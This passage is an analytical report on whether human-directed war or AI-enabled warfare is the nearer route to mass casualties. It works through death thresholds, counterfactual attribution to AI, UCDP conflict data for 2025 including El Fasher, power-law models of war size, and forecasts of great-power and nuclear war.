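# Human-directed war and AI-enabled warfare: which is the nearer route to mass casualties

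## What is being compared, and over what period

Human-directed war is armed violence in which people choose the targets and the weapons don't need artificial intelligence (AI) to kill. AI-enabled warfare is armed violence in which AI finds, ranks or attacks targets, or advises people on the use of force. Organized violence of every kind killed about 244,600 people in 2025, according to Uppsala University's *UCDP record number of conflicts between states*, and armed forces are quickly bringing AI into warfare. Governments, philanthropic funders and researchers therefore have to judge whether human-directed war or AI-enabled warfare is more likely to cause mass killing in the coming decades.

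Which route is nearer depends on four choices that people arguing about it often leave unstated: how many deaths count as "mass", how far ahead to look, what part the AI plays, and whether to count every death where AI was in use or only those that would not have happened without it. Changing any one of these choices can reverse the answer.

### How many deaths count

Definitions of catastrophe range from about 50 deaths to more than 800 million. The lowest threshold is in California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, which regulates the developers of the most capable AI models. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Datasets on war count conflicts rather than catastrophes, and their thresholds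 can be lower still. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) records an armed conflict from 25 battle-related deaths in a calendar year and calls it a war from 1,000. Our World in Data's *Counting conflict deaths* explains that some other datasets require 500 or 1,000 deaths, while some include disputes in which nobody died.

People who study global catastrophes use a much higher threshold. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, require at least one million deaths, within minutes to several years and across several regions. They chose a number from the middle of a range that Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković had left open, in which 10,000 deaths might not amount to a global catastrophe and 10 million would. The exact threshold matters for military AI because some plausible attacks would kill hundreds of thousands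 of people but might not reach a million, whereas it hardly matters for an event that would obviously kill hundreds of millions.

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) defines a nuclear catastrophe as one or more incidents in which nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* uses the same number for a catastrophe caused by AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) sets the highest threshold, defining a global catastrophe as one that kills more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period before that period ends. Williams and colleagues put the toll of the Second World War at about 80 million, which is about a tenth of the deaths needed to meet that threshold today.

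The institute's own panel shows how far the threshold moves the answer. In May and June 2026 it asked AI experts about harm from AI by the end of 2050. For an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, the median expert gave 62%. For the death of more than 10% of humanity, the median was 1% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 5% if it is rapid. So one person can quote this panel to show that an AI disaster is more likely than not, and another can quote it to show that one is remote. (Neither figure is a forecast of war deaths. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would satisfy the lower threshold.)

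Thirteen conflicts each passed 1,000 battle-related deaths in 2025, so wars of that size can be counted rather than forecast. No conflict passed a million recorded deaths that year, since the total for all conflicts was fewer than 250,000. One million is probably the most useful dividing line for this comparison, because people can rely mostly on records below it but need models and judgement above it.

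The definitions also differ in the period, area or incident over which deaths are counted. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, asks about more than a million direct deaths within a single year. A war that killed 300,000 people a year for four years would pass a million in total but never meet that test, and if it stayed within one region it would also fail the test of Maas and colleagues. The California law applies to single incidents. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, according to *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a summary by the law firm Goodwin, so most of what the US armed forces do with AI would seem to fall outside it.

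### How far ahead, and what "nearer" means

"Nearer" can mean that an event is more likely within some fixed period, or that it will probably come sooner. People also use it loosely for the risk that deserves attention first, often meaning the one with more expected deaths (the probability of an event multiplied by the number of people it would kill). The more likely event can have fewer expected deaths. Suppose, using invented figures, that over the same ten years a regional war has a 20% chance of happening and would kill 2 million people, while a global catastrophe has a 1% chance and would kill 800 million. The war is twenty times as likely, but it has 400,000 expected deaths compared with 8 million for the catastrophe. Someone who wants to know what to prepare for this decade and someone who wants to minimise deaths over the long run could agree on these probabilities and death tolls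 and still disagree about which risk to work on.

The two risks may grow at different rates, so timing needs separate treatment. In the slow-progress scenario of the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert puts a global catastrophe from AI at 0.08% by 2030 and 1% by 2050, so more than nine-tenths of the risk to 2050 falls after 2030. A funder with a five-year programme and a funder with a twenty-five-year one therefore face quite different problems, even if they agree on every forecast. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) rest much of their argument in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* on timing. They argue that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important, and that people who misuse AI are likely to do any given kind of harm well before an AI system does it on its own initiative.

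It helps to consider the next five years separately from the longer period to 2050. In the next five years, armies will fight mostly with weapons and software they already own or are testing. Over the longer period, the answer depends heavily on how capable AI becomes, which nobody knows.

Published forecasts don't fit either window exactly. *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a survey of 272 experts, looks five years ahead, Samotsvety looks ten years ahead, and Williams and colleagues look to 2045. Converting the forecasts to a yearly chance makes them roughly comparable. If the probability over n years is P, and the chance is the same each year, the yearly chance is 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n). A 20% chance over ten years comes to 2.2% a year, one of several conversions that Williams and colleagues make for older surveys. Assuming a constant yearly chance is tolerable for a long-standing danger such as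 nuclear war but poor for AI, where most forecasters expect the danger to change as the technology does. A cruder mistake to watch for is comparing a ten-year figure for war with a figure for AI that runs to 2050 or 2100, and reading the larger number as the larger risk.

### What part the AI plays

AI can enter a war at several points, and who makes the decisive choice changes from one to the next.

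| Role of AI | What the software does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | People choose the target and fire |
| Decision support | Processes intelligence and proposes targets or actions | A human approves or rejects the proposal |
| Guidance in a weapon's last seconds | Corrects the aim or keeps the weapon on its target | A human has already chosen the target |
| Autonomous weapon | Selects and attacks targets after activation | A human decides when and where to activate it; the software picks the individual target |
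| Advice in a nuclear crisis | Interprets warning data or recommends a response | Political and military leaders decide whether to launch |

Maas and colleagues give examples from well before the current wave of AI. Navies fired torpedoes that homed in on sound in the Second World War, and dozens of countries protect their warships with guns that can shoot down incoming missiles without waiting for an order. Such weapons act on their own once someone has launched or activated them, and the oldest contain nothing that an engineer would now call AI. In the 1991 Gulf War, the US military used an AI tool to plan transport and supply. The tool did not choose targets or advise anyone on the use of force, so it falls outside AI-enabled warfare.

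The killing of the Iranian nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in 2020 belongs close to the third row of the table. A human operator more than 1,000 miles away fired a machine gun by remote control, and software reportedly corrected for a delay of more than 1.5 seconds in the link. The operator could hardly have hit a moving target without this correction, but people chose the victim and fired the gun. The usual example for the fourth row is the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone. A 2021 UN report suggested that it may have attacked fleeing soldiers in Libya without human control, and the evidence does not support a much stronger claim. Drones capable of full autonomy have reportedly flown in Ukraine as well, but outsiders have found it hard to establish whether anyone switched that mode on, since a drone's wreckage does not show this.

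In the last row, AI is not part of any weapon. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) lists a greater likelihood of false alarms in early-warning systems among the dangers. If a leader launched missiles after such an alarm, a human would have given the order and the missiles would need no AI, but the AI would have produced the false warning that led to the order.

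"Humans or AI" is therefore a false choice for most of this range. In four of the five rows a human picks the target or gives the order, and in the other a human still decides to send the weapon out. The remaining contrast is between fighting with AI and fighting without it, and a single war can include both, with unguided shells on one stretch of the front and self-guiding drones on the next.

Forecasters have run into the same difficulty. Samotsvety lets one event count under every heading it fits, so a biological weapon invented by AI and used in a third world war would count as an AI catastrophe, a biological one and a world war. Even with that rule, one of its forecasters was unsure whether wars caused by AI belonged under AI. Readers therefore cannot add the group's figures for war and AI, or treat the difference between them as the difference between two separate risks. Some members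 of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel went further, arguing that AI is becoming so involved in every path to catastrophe that a path without it is hard to imagine. Others on the panel disagreed and treated the main non-AI dangers as substantial risks in their own right.

### Deaths with AI present and deaths that AI caused

The number of deaths something causes depends on the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without it. Suppose AI software proposes a building as a target, an officer approves it, and a bomb kills ten people inside. AI was involved in all ten deaths, but it caused none of them if the air force had already planned to bomb the same building that night. It caused all ten if human analysts would never have found the building and nobody would otherwise have attacked it.

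The same reasoning works for a whole war, or for a probability. Let r be the number of deaths without AI, and let AI multiply it by m. The toll with AI is then mr, and AI has added mr − r. The attributable share is the added part divided by the whole:

(mr − r) / mr = (m − 1) / m

If AI raises the toll of a war from 100 deaths to 120, m is 1.2 and the share is 0.2 / 1.2, or one sixth. People often answer one fifth, which is the increase divided by the smaller toll. When m is 2 the share is a half, and when m is 10 it is nine tenths. If m is below 1, the share is negative and AI has saved lives, as it would if better aim spared more bystanders than faster targeting killed. The formula does not apply when r is zero. If a kind of attack would be impossible without AI, all of its deaths are attributable to AI.

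The shares of deaths attributable to each cause do not have to add up to one, because a death can depend on more than one cause. In the war with 120 deaths, 20 people would have lived if there had been no AI, and all 120 would have lived if nobody had decided to fight. AI's share is therefore one sixth, and the human decision's share is all of it. The same 20 deaths count toward both shares, so human-directed war and AI-enabled warfare are not mutually exclusive.

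Estimating m is difficult because nobody can observe the same war without AI. An army without targeting software might have struck fewer buildings. It might also have struck just as many on worse information, or shelled the whole district, in which case m could fall below 1. Careful analysts state which of these they assume. They also avoid comparing the war with whatever better use of AI they can imagine, because even a nuclear war fought without AI would then count as caused by AI, on the ground that a wiser system would have prevented it. SB 53 takes a middle course with the words "materially contribute", which require more than AI's presence but don't specify how much more.

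A published forecast of war usually includes whatever effect the forecasters expected AI to have, so adding a separate estimate for AI would count that effect twice.

The comparison starts with deaths in current wars, the nearest available guide to r, and then considers the chance of a war many times deadlier. Estimates of what AI adds come next, covering the deaths that AI targeting has already added, whether AI-enabled weapons could kill millions by themselves, and how much AI raises the chance of a nuclear war or a great-power war, meaning one fought directly between the most powerful states. Expert forecasts that compare the two risks follow, because these estimates can be used to check them. The decision about which risk to put first draws on all of this evidence.

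## Counting the deaths that wars cause now

Recorded war deaths are an imperfect estimate of r, the toll without AI, because many deaths go unreported and some armies already use AI. Most comparisons start from UCDP's totals, so they depend on which deaths UCDP counts.

### How UCDP counts

UCDP's basic unit is the event, an incident in which a government or an organized group uses armed force and directly kills at least one person at an identifiable place and time. The *UCDP Georeferenced Event Dataset Codebook* (Högbladh, 2026) defines "arms" as any material means, from manufactured weapons to sticks, stones, fire and water, so a massacre with clubs counts in the same way as a missile strike.

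Each event goes into exactly one of three categories. State-based conflict is fighting in which at least one side is a government. Non-state conflict is fighting between organized groups that are not governments, such as militias or drug cartels. One-sided violence is the deliberate killing of civilians by a government or an organized armed group. The threshold of 25 deaths a year applies to perpetrators of one-sided violence as well as to conflicts.

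UCDP's count of deaths from one-sided violence is much lower than the number of civilians who die in wars, though readers often mistake it for that number. If an army shells a town imprecisely and kills 40 residents, UCDP counts the deaths under state-based conflict, unless reports or context make clear that the army was aiming at civilians. If soldiers line up 40 residents and shoot them, UCDP counts those deaths as one-sided violence. It will usually count deaths from an air strike on a badly chosen target under state-based conflict, whether or not AI helped to choose it.

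UCDP's staff find events by searching the main news agencies every month for words such as "kill" and "massacre". They add local media, social media and reports by the UN and human rights groups, then look for more detail on unclear cases. They give each event a low, a best and a high estimate of deaths, and UCDP's published totals are generally the sum of the best estimates. Suppose a hospital reports 12 dead after a raid, a local monitoring group names 20 victims, and the raiders claim to have killed 200. Staff might enter 12 as the low estimate and 20 as both the best and the high, and discard the raiders' claim. Högbladh describes UCDP as highly conservative about death tolls.

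Therese Pettersson, who leads the project, told Fadel (2026), in *Global violence reaches record levels due to war and attacks on civilians*, that UCDP usually believes warring parties when they admit their own losses but not necessarily when they claim to have killed the enemy. UCDP may therefore undercount the losses of a government that hides them well. This could matter for the war in Ukraine, where neither government regularly publishes its casualties. *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (Bartlett, 2026) gives UCDP's figures for 2025 as 77,700 deaths on the Russian side and 14,000 on the Ukrainian side.

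UCDP counts only direct deaths, so it excludes people who die of hunger or disease because of a war. It also excludes people whom a government kills in its own prisons. It misses killings that nobody reports, and it keeps an event out of its yearly release until its staff have enough detail to classify it. Högbladh says the purpose of the data is to compare conflicts and years, and that they will not give the most complete picture of any one war.

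### The toll in 2025

| Category | Deaths in 2025 | Number of conflicts or perpetrators |
|---|---|---|
| State-based conflict | about 153,000 | 65 conflicts, 8 of them between states |
| One-sided violence | about 76,500 | 55 governments and armed groups |
| Non-state conflict | about 14,500 | 75 conflicts |
| All organized violence | about 244,600 | |

The three categories add up to 244,000 because of rounding. A few wars account for most of the deaths. Uppsala University attributes at least 94,700 deaths to the war between Russia and Ukraine, which is 62% of the state-based total. Bartlett gives 14,400 for the war between Israel and Hamas and 12,200 for the fighting between Sudan's army and its main paramilitary opponent. The other 62 state-based conflicts caused about 32,000 deaths, or roughly 500 each. Eight of the conflicts were between states, the most since the series began in 1946.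 Apart from the war in Ukraine, these added little to the year's toll, and they matter more as a sign of how likely a larger war is.

The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) publishes a yearly report from the same data. *Conflict Trends* (Rustad, 2026) rounds the 244,600 deaths up to 245,000. It calls 2025 the third most violent year since the Cold War, while Uppsala University calls it the second most violent since the Rwandan genocide of 1994. The rankings agree, because Rustad's includes 1994 itself. Rustad also describes all 245,000 as "battle-related deaths", a term UCDP uses only for deaths in fighting between two armed sides. Adding the 76,500 victims of one-sided violence to PRIO's total would therefore count them twice. PRIO's web page for the paper gives a total of more than 255,000, which doesn't match the sum of the three categories and is probably a mistake.

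Comparing 2025 with earlier years is hard because UCDP revises its figures when better information arrives. *Organized Violence 1989–2023, and the Prevalence of Organized Crime Groups*, by Davies, Engström and colleagues, put deaths in 2022 at 310,000, well above the 244,600 for 2025. But in the current ranking only one year since 1994 is above 2025, and DW's *'Conflict Trends': Civil wars, international fights hit high* (2026) identifies it as 2021, the worst year of the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region. Both can be right only if UCDP has since cut its figure for 2022 to below 244,600. UCDP also revises figures upward. *Organized violence 1989–2024*, by Davies, Pettersson and Sollenberg (2025), counted almost 160,000 deaths for 2024, and a year later UCDP's figure for 2024 was 187,000. The total for 2025 could easily change by as much.

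Revisions to the death counts would affect the comparison with 1994 less. DW puts the deaths in the Rwandan genocide at about 800,000, more than three times the toll of all organized violence in 2025.

There is no total yet for 2026. UCDP releases provisional data on events each month, some still under review, and the year now includes a war between the United States and Iran. VIEWS, a forecasting project that Håvard Hegre leads at PRIO, predicts deaths in state-based conflict for each country. According to ReliefWeb, VIEWS correctly predicted seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six in 2023. That record is useful for deciding where to send aid, but predicting the countries is easier than predicting the toll because many wars last for years. Hegre presents the 2026 forecast as a warning that Sudan may get much worse.

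An average over many years is a steadier basis for projecting deaths from organized violence than the latest annual total. *Deaths in armed conflicts since the end of the Cold War*, from Our World in Data, gives 4.2 million deaths from 1989 to 2025, which is about 114,000 a year, or 1.1 million in a decade. At the 2025 rate, the total for a decade would be about 2.4 million. *Organized violence, 1989–2019* (Pettersson and Öberg, 2020) put the 2019 total at almost 75,600. A projection from that figure would have been about 760,000 for a decade, and would not have anticipated the war in Tigray or the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

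The long-term average may now be too low, though. Rustad finds that the past five years produced more battle deaths than the twenty years before them. One to two and a half million direct deaths per decade seems a reasonable estimate from the record, provided no war much larger than the current ones breaks out. On that estimate, ordinary wars will probably kill more than a million people in total over the next ten years, without any single war coming close to that number.

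### El Fasher

One-sided violence killed 14,200 people in 2024 and 76,500 in 2025. This increase of 62,300 is larger than the rise in total deaths, and most of it comes from El Fasher, the Sudanese army's last stronghold in the Darfur region of western Sudan. The Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group that has fought the army since April 2023, besieged the city for 18 months and captured it on about 26 and 27 October 2025.

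The UN Human Rights Council's *Sudan* (2026) reports the findings of a UN fact-finding mission that interviewed 320 witnesses and victims from the area. The RSF cut off food, water and medicine. It shelled the city and the camps for displaced people around it, and attacked hospitals, markets and communal kitchens. It also dug trenches and raised more than 31 kilometres of earthen walls so that people could not leave. When its fighters entered, they picked out victims by ethnicity, often by asking. Witnesses heard them say, "Is there anyone Zaghawa among you?", referring to one of Darfur's non-Arab communities. The mission concluded that the killings bore the hallmarks of genocide.

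Most of the documented killing at the end was done with guns at short range. UN News (2026) describes RSF fighters firing heavy weapons into a crowd of about 1,000 people sheltering in a university dormitory, killing around 500. In *Conflicts around the globe hit highest levels since World War II* (Martin and Akinwotu, 2026), a Sudan specialist says fighters also rounded up young men and shot them on camera.

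The number of people killed in El Fasher is much less certain than who killed them. Just after the city fell, Sudan War Monitor's *Thousands killed and others escape in chaotic rout of El Fasher defenders* estimated at least 3,000 dead, including soldiers. Within days, an RSF commander estimated that at least 7,000 civilians had been killed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Top RSF commander estimates at least 7,000 civilians killed in El Fasher* (2025). The UN human rights office later documented more than 6,000 killings in three days. allAfrica reports that at least 4,400 of these were inside the city and over 1,600 on the roads out. The office called the true toll "undoubtedly significantly higher". Martin and Akinwotu give a figure of more than 60,000, which they attribute to the UN.

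Satellite images suggest that the documented cases are a small part of the total. Researchers at Yale University saw objects consistent with human remains, "likely in the tens of thousands", though JURIST's *Yale researchers document evidence of mass killings in Sudan’s El-Fasher* (2025) quotes their warning against using the images to estimate deaths. In UCDP's totals, governments committed almost 5,900 of the year's one-sided killings. That leaves about 70,600 for all armed groups worldwide, which is the upper limit for the RSF. A toll of about 60,000 is below that limit and matches the increase from 2024 if one-sided killing elsewhere stayed roughly level.

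If UCDP counted 60,000 deaths in El Fasher and the true toll was 6,000, the global total for 2025 would fall to about 191,000, hardly more than in 2024. The claim that 2025 was exceptionally deadly therefore depends on how many people died in El Fasher over a few days or weeks.

El Fasher is a good test of the claim that mass killing needs no advanced technology, though the RSF did have some. The mission's witnesses described drones, heavy artillery and electronic warfare, and the mission found signs of outside military supply in breach of an arms embargo. Africanews' *Sudan civilian killings doubled in 2025 compared to year before, says UN* (2026) reports that the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, has said long-range drones are spreading harm to parts of Sudan far from the front. Drones and artillery helped the RSF wear the city down and keep people inside. But a human pilot can fly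 a drone without any AI, and a witness on the ground could not tell whether software was helping to steer it, so the testimony can't rule out AI in the siege.

AI had no evident role in the executions. The RSF needed enough armed men willing to kill and a trapped population that no one came to protect. If AI did not change how many people died in the executions, m is 1 and AI's attributable share is zero. So the claim holds for tens of thousands of deaths, and Rwanda extends it to hundreds of thousands. Both massacres required many people willing to kill at close range. Autonomous weapons might one day remove that requirement, so El Fasher is weak evidence about what such weapons could add.

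### Deaths from hunger and disease

The mission also heard of people in El Fasher who died before the RSF entered the city. Residents ate animal fodder and hides. Children and older people starved, and patients died of malaria and moderate injuries because the one hospital still working was short of medicine and staff. None of these deaths belongs in UCDP's count, although the siege caused them and the mission treats starvation there as a war crime.

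Researchers usually estimate such indirect deaths as part of excess mortality:

excess deaths = deaths during the war − deaths expected without it

Indirect deaths are the excess deaths that remain after subtracting the violent ones. Estimating them requires the death rate before the war and a survey or register of deaths during it, and Sudan has little data on either. ADF Magazine reports estimates from before El Fasher fell of as many as 150,000 deaths since April 2023, but these don't separate people who were shot or shelled from people who starved. Nathaniel Raymond, who runs the Yale research group, declined to give a number because many of the people who would do the counting are dead or displaced. For Tigray, DW reports "hundreds of thousands" of deaths between 2020 and 2022, also without separating violent deaths from indirect ones.

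A rough calculation shows how many deaths the counts could miss. About 24.6 million people in Sudan faced food shortages between December 2024 and May 2025, ADF Magazine reports. Suppose hunger and disease caused one extra death a year for every 1,000 of them, a rate invented for illustration. That would be 24,600 deaths, twice what UCDP recorded for the fighting between the army and the RSF in 2025. At four per 1,000 it would be about 98,000, more than the recorded deaths in the war between Russia and Ukraine, so a modest change in an unmeasured death rate can change which war looks deadliest.

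Death totals that include indirect deaths are not comparable with totals that leave them out. The figure of 150,000 for Sudan may include famine deaths and covers more than two years, while UCDP's 94,700 for Ukraine covers violent deaths in a single year. The same mismatch can distort a comparison between war and AI. Samotsvety's forecasts cover only direct deaths, so they can fairly be compared with UCDP's totals. If a catastrophe's toll is defined as everyone who dies in it, the matching war figure has to include deaths from hunger and disease, and most current wars have no such figure. Leaving out indirect deaths makes human-directed war look less deadly than it is, probably by a wide margin in poor countries under siege.

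### How much of the total is free of AI

Armed forces have reportedly used AI in the two deadliest state-based conflicts of 2025, in drones over Ukraine and in choosing targets in Gaza. These wars account for 109,100 of the 244,600 deaths, or 45%, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole total to human-directed war. Attributing all 109,100 to AI would be a worse mistake, since shells, mines, rifles and human-piloted drones also kill people in both wars.

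The attributable share offers a middle option between the two. If, for illustration, AI raised the toll of both wars by 10%, then m is 1.1 and the share is 0.1 / 1.1, or one eleventh. AI would have added about 9,900 deaths, which is 4% of all deaths from organized violence in 2025, and r for the year would be about 234,700. If AI had doubled the toll of both wars, it would have added about 54,600 deaths, or 22% of the total. More than three-quarters of the year's deaths would still have happened without AI, as long as it made little difference in Sudan and the smaller conflicts.

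UCDP's data cannot show which value of m is right. For each event, its staff record who fought, where and when, and how many died on each side, but not the type of weapon or any software used with it.

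## Estimating the chance of a much deadlier war

The estimate of one to two and a half million direct deaths per decade assumes that no much larger war breaks out. We can't judge how safe that assumption is from recent averages, because a few enormous wars account for most war deaths. The Correlates of War project, an academic dataset, lists 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003 and caused at least 1,000 battle deaths each. Stephen Clare's *Great power conflict*, published by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, puts the median of these wars at 8,000 battle deaths and the mean at 334,000. That mean implies a total of about 31.7 million battle deaths, of which the Second World War accounts for 16.6 million. Without that war, the mean would drop to about 161,000.

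Most decades contain no war of that size, so an average over a few decades leaves out about half the deaths in the long record. It also can't measure the risk of a war larger than any so far. Estimating the risk of wars that large or larger requires a model of how the sizes of wars are distributed.

### The power law of war deaths

The usual model comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a British pioneer of weather forecasting who also studied war. In the 1940s he proposed that wars break out at a constant average rate and that their sizes follow a power law, under which huge events are rare but far less rare than under a bell curve. Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist, tested both ideas on the 95 wars in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018) and found that the record fits them. Under the power law, the chance that a war reaches a given size is:

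P(X ≥ x) = (x / x_min)^−(α − 1)

X is the number of battle deaths in a war, and x is the threshold. The pattern holds only above a minimum size, x_min, and the exponent α sets how quickly the chance falls as x grows. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), Clauset's later chapter on the same analysis, gives α as 1.53 ± 0.07 and x_min as 7,061 battle deaths. Only 51 of the 95 wars were that large, so multiplying the formula's result by 51/95 gives the chance for any new interstate war.

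For one million battle deaths, x / x_min is 141.6, and 141.6^−0.53 is 0.072. Multiplying by 51/95 gives 0.039, or about one war in 26. A new interstate war began every 1.91 years on average, or about 5.2 per decade. The chance that at least one war in a decade passes a million battle deaths is therefore 1 − (1 − 0.039)^5.2, or 19%.

| Battle deaths | Share of interstate wars that reach this size | Chance of at least one in 10 years | Chance of at least one in 25 years |
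|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3.9% | 19% | 40% |
| 10 million | 1.1% | 6% | 14% |

A common mistake is to use α as the exponent instead of α − 1. For a million deaths, this gives 0.05% instead of 7.2%.

Counts of battle deaths also leave out most civilian deaths. Clare puts the full toll of the Second World War at 66 million, four times its battle deaths. If that ratio held in future, a war with 250,000 battle deaths would kill a million people in total. The ten-year chances would then rise to 36% for a million total deaths and 12% for 10 million. The ratio varies a lot between wars, so these are rough upper figures. The estimates also exclude civil wars. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) gives a median of only 684 battle deaths for civil wars since 1946, but the Chinese civil war passed a million.

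Rare, very large wars matter so much because the chance of a war falls more slowly than its death toll rises. Each tenfold increase in size divides the chance of a war at least that large by 10^0.53, or about 3.4, so wars in each tenfold band contribute about three times as many expected deaths as those in the band below. Because α is below 2, this growth continues without limit and the mathematical mean is infinite. Real wars can't kill more people than exist, so the true mean is finite, but its value depends on where the pattern stops. If wars follow Clauset's fit up to some ceiling, and any war that would have passed the ceiling stops there, then a ceiling of 10 million battle deaths gives an expected 1.3 million battle deaths from interstate wars per decade. A ceiling of 100 million gives 3.8 million, and a ceiling of one billion gives 11 million. The historical record can't settle which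 ceiling is right, because no war has come near the higher two.

Clauset puts the chance of a war at least as large as the Second World War at 43% per century, but that estimate depends on a single war of that size. His basic simulation draws the size of each new war at random from a historical list of 95 wars, so each has a 1 in 95 chance of matching the largest. With about 52 wars per century, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (94/95)^52, which is close to 43%.

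The results are also sensitive to the fit. Changing α by its margin of error moves the ten-year chance of a war with 10 million battle deaths from about 4% to 10%. In *How bad could a war get?*, Clare and Rani Martin reviewed seven published fits and found values of α from 1.35 to 1.74. With the other inputs unchanged, those values give a chance of between 20% and 1.3%, respectively. Only two of the works they reviewed tested other distributions, and in both the alternatives also fitted the data well. Some of these alternatives have thinner tails, which would make the largest wars much less likely.

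Claudio Cioffi-Revilla and Manus Midlarsky gave two reasons in 2004 to expect a thinner tail. They argued that public pressure for peace grows as a war draws in more of the population, and that the diplomacy and logistics of enormous wars become too difficult to manage. Clare and Martin discuss both explanations but aren't fully convinced by either. Nuclear weapons weaken the second in particular, since a country can fire missiles at cities without supplying an army there.

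### Whether war has declined

The power law gives a forecast only if wars still start and escalate as they did in the past. Steven Pinker argues in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* that violence of many kinds has declined over centuries and that war between great powers has become less likely. People who share this view credit democracy, alliances, trade and international organizations. They could once cite *Apparent decline of war*, a 2011 news item reporting that yearly battle deaths had fallen by more than 90% since the late 1940s. But the late 1940s included the Chinese civil war, so almost any later period would have looked peaceful by comparison.

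Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb reject the claim of a decline. Their chapter in Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) covers conflicts throughout the common era, focusing on those with more than 50,000 deaths. They rescale the death tolls to remove the upper limit set by world population, then fit the tail with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare, very large events. They also allow for errors in old casualty figures. They find no decrease in risk and argue that people who track yearly averages underestimate it. Cirillo adds in *Forecasting* (2020) that large conflicts are so far apart that a few decades of relative peace are statistically meaningless.

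Clauset tested whether the risk of large wars has changed. He called a war "large" if it had at least 26,625 battle deaths, which puts it in the top quarter. Nineteen large wars began from 1823 to 1939, one every 6.2 years, but only five began from 1940 to 2003, one every 12.8 years. He then simulated many histories in which the risk never changed, and about 62% of them contained a 64-year stretch with five or fewer large wars. A lull like the one after 1940 is therefore more likely than not to occur at some point even if the risk stays constant. Clauset estimates that the pattern would have to last another 100 to 140 years to become statistically significant.

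The 62% figure may make the peace look more ordinary than it was, because it counts a quiet stretch anywhere in the simulated history. Pinker's supporters mean a particular stretch, the one that began with the Second World War and nuclear weapons. At the average rate for the whole record, 24 large wars in 181 years, a 64-year stretch chosen in advance should contain about 8.5 large wars. If wars arrive independently, the chance of five or fewer is about 15%. That is still too high to rule out luck, but it supports the view that nothing changed much less than the 62% does.

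Clauset's failure to find a change doesn't show that there was none. The observed rate of large wars halved after 1940, and the data would look the same if the true rate had halved too. He accepts that some change may have happened but thinks it can't have been dramatic. Bear Braumoeller reached a similar result in *Only the Dead* (2019). He looked for a date since 1815 when the severity of wars shifted and found none that stood out from chance. He also had too few large wars to work with, and both men relied on Correlates of War data, which leave out many countries before the Second World War.

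Part of the dispute is over whether to measure war deaths per head or in absolute numbers. Pinker's side often divides deaths by world population, which has grown so much in two centuries that the result nearly always shows a decline. Clauset objects that this treats a war in Yemen as if it should become more violent when Canada's population grows. Deaths per head are still the right measure of a random person's risk of dying in war. For a threshold such as one million deaths, absolute numbers matter, and the evidence that they have declined is weaker.

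A cautious forecaster might therefore use both the historical rate and half of it. Halving the rate lowers the ten-year chance of a war with a million battle deaths from 19% to 10%, and of one with 10 million from 6% to 3%. The war in Ukraine is a reason not to use a much lower rate, since UCDP's death count for 2025 alone is more than three times Clauset's threshold for a large war.

### A war between great powers

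The power law gives every interstate war the same chance of reaching a given death toll, whoever is fighting. A war between two small states is much less likely to kill 10 million people than one between the United States and China, so some forecasters estimate the chance of a great-power war separately. Clare starts from the rate over the past 500 years, which was about two such wars per century, or a 2% chance each year. At that rate, the chance of at least one in the next 80 years would be 1 − 0.98^80, or about 80%.

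He thinks this is too high, because the world has gone about 80 years without a great-power war. His model weighs two hypotheses: that the yearly chance is still 2%, and that it fell to 0.4% after 1945. He starts with 65% confidence in the first. Going 77 years without such a war has a 21% chance if the yearly risk is 2% and a 73% chance if it is 0.4%, so his confidence in the first hypothesis drops to 35%. Weighting the hypotheses this way gives a 45% chance of a great-power war by 2100, or 22% by 2050 if the risk is spread evenly. Five Samotsvety forecasters who discussed the 45% estimate thought 23.5% was more accurate.

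Clare's later overall estimate in the 80,000 Hours profile is higher, about one in three before 2050, because he also considers current tensions and other people's forecasts. He expects the next great-power war to cause fewer than a million casualties, with some chance of massive escalation. In March 2023, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of a third world war with more than 10 million deaths before 2050 at 20%. This is close to the power law's 14% over 25 years for battle deaths alone. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, since the forecasters may have looked at the same historical record.

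Williams and colleagues collected more recent forecasts from experts in 2024. The median forecast was a 10% chance that fighting between China and the United States would kill more than 500 people in a single year before 2030, and 5% for the United States and Russia. The 10% is equivalent to about 1.8% a year, nearly the historical rate for all great-power wars, although a clash with 500 deaths might stop well short of a war. The median forecast for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which the United States might not resist, was 25%.

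### Forecasts of a nuclear catastrophe

The power law is even less useful for nuclear war. The only nuclear attacks so far were on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and Japan had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Williams and colleagues therefore asked nuclear policy specialists and superforecasters to judge how likely it is that, by 2045, nuclear weapons will kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. Superforecasters are generalists with a strong measured record on short-range questions. A separate group from the US public answered a shorter survey.

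| Group | People | Median forecast | Middle half of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 110 | 5% | 1% to 18.5% |
| Superforecasters | 41 | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% |
| US public | 401 | 10% | 1% to 35% |

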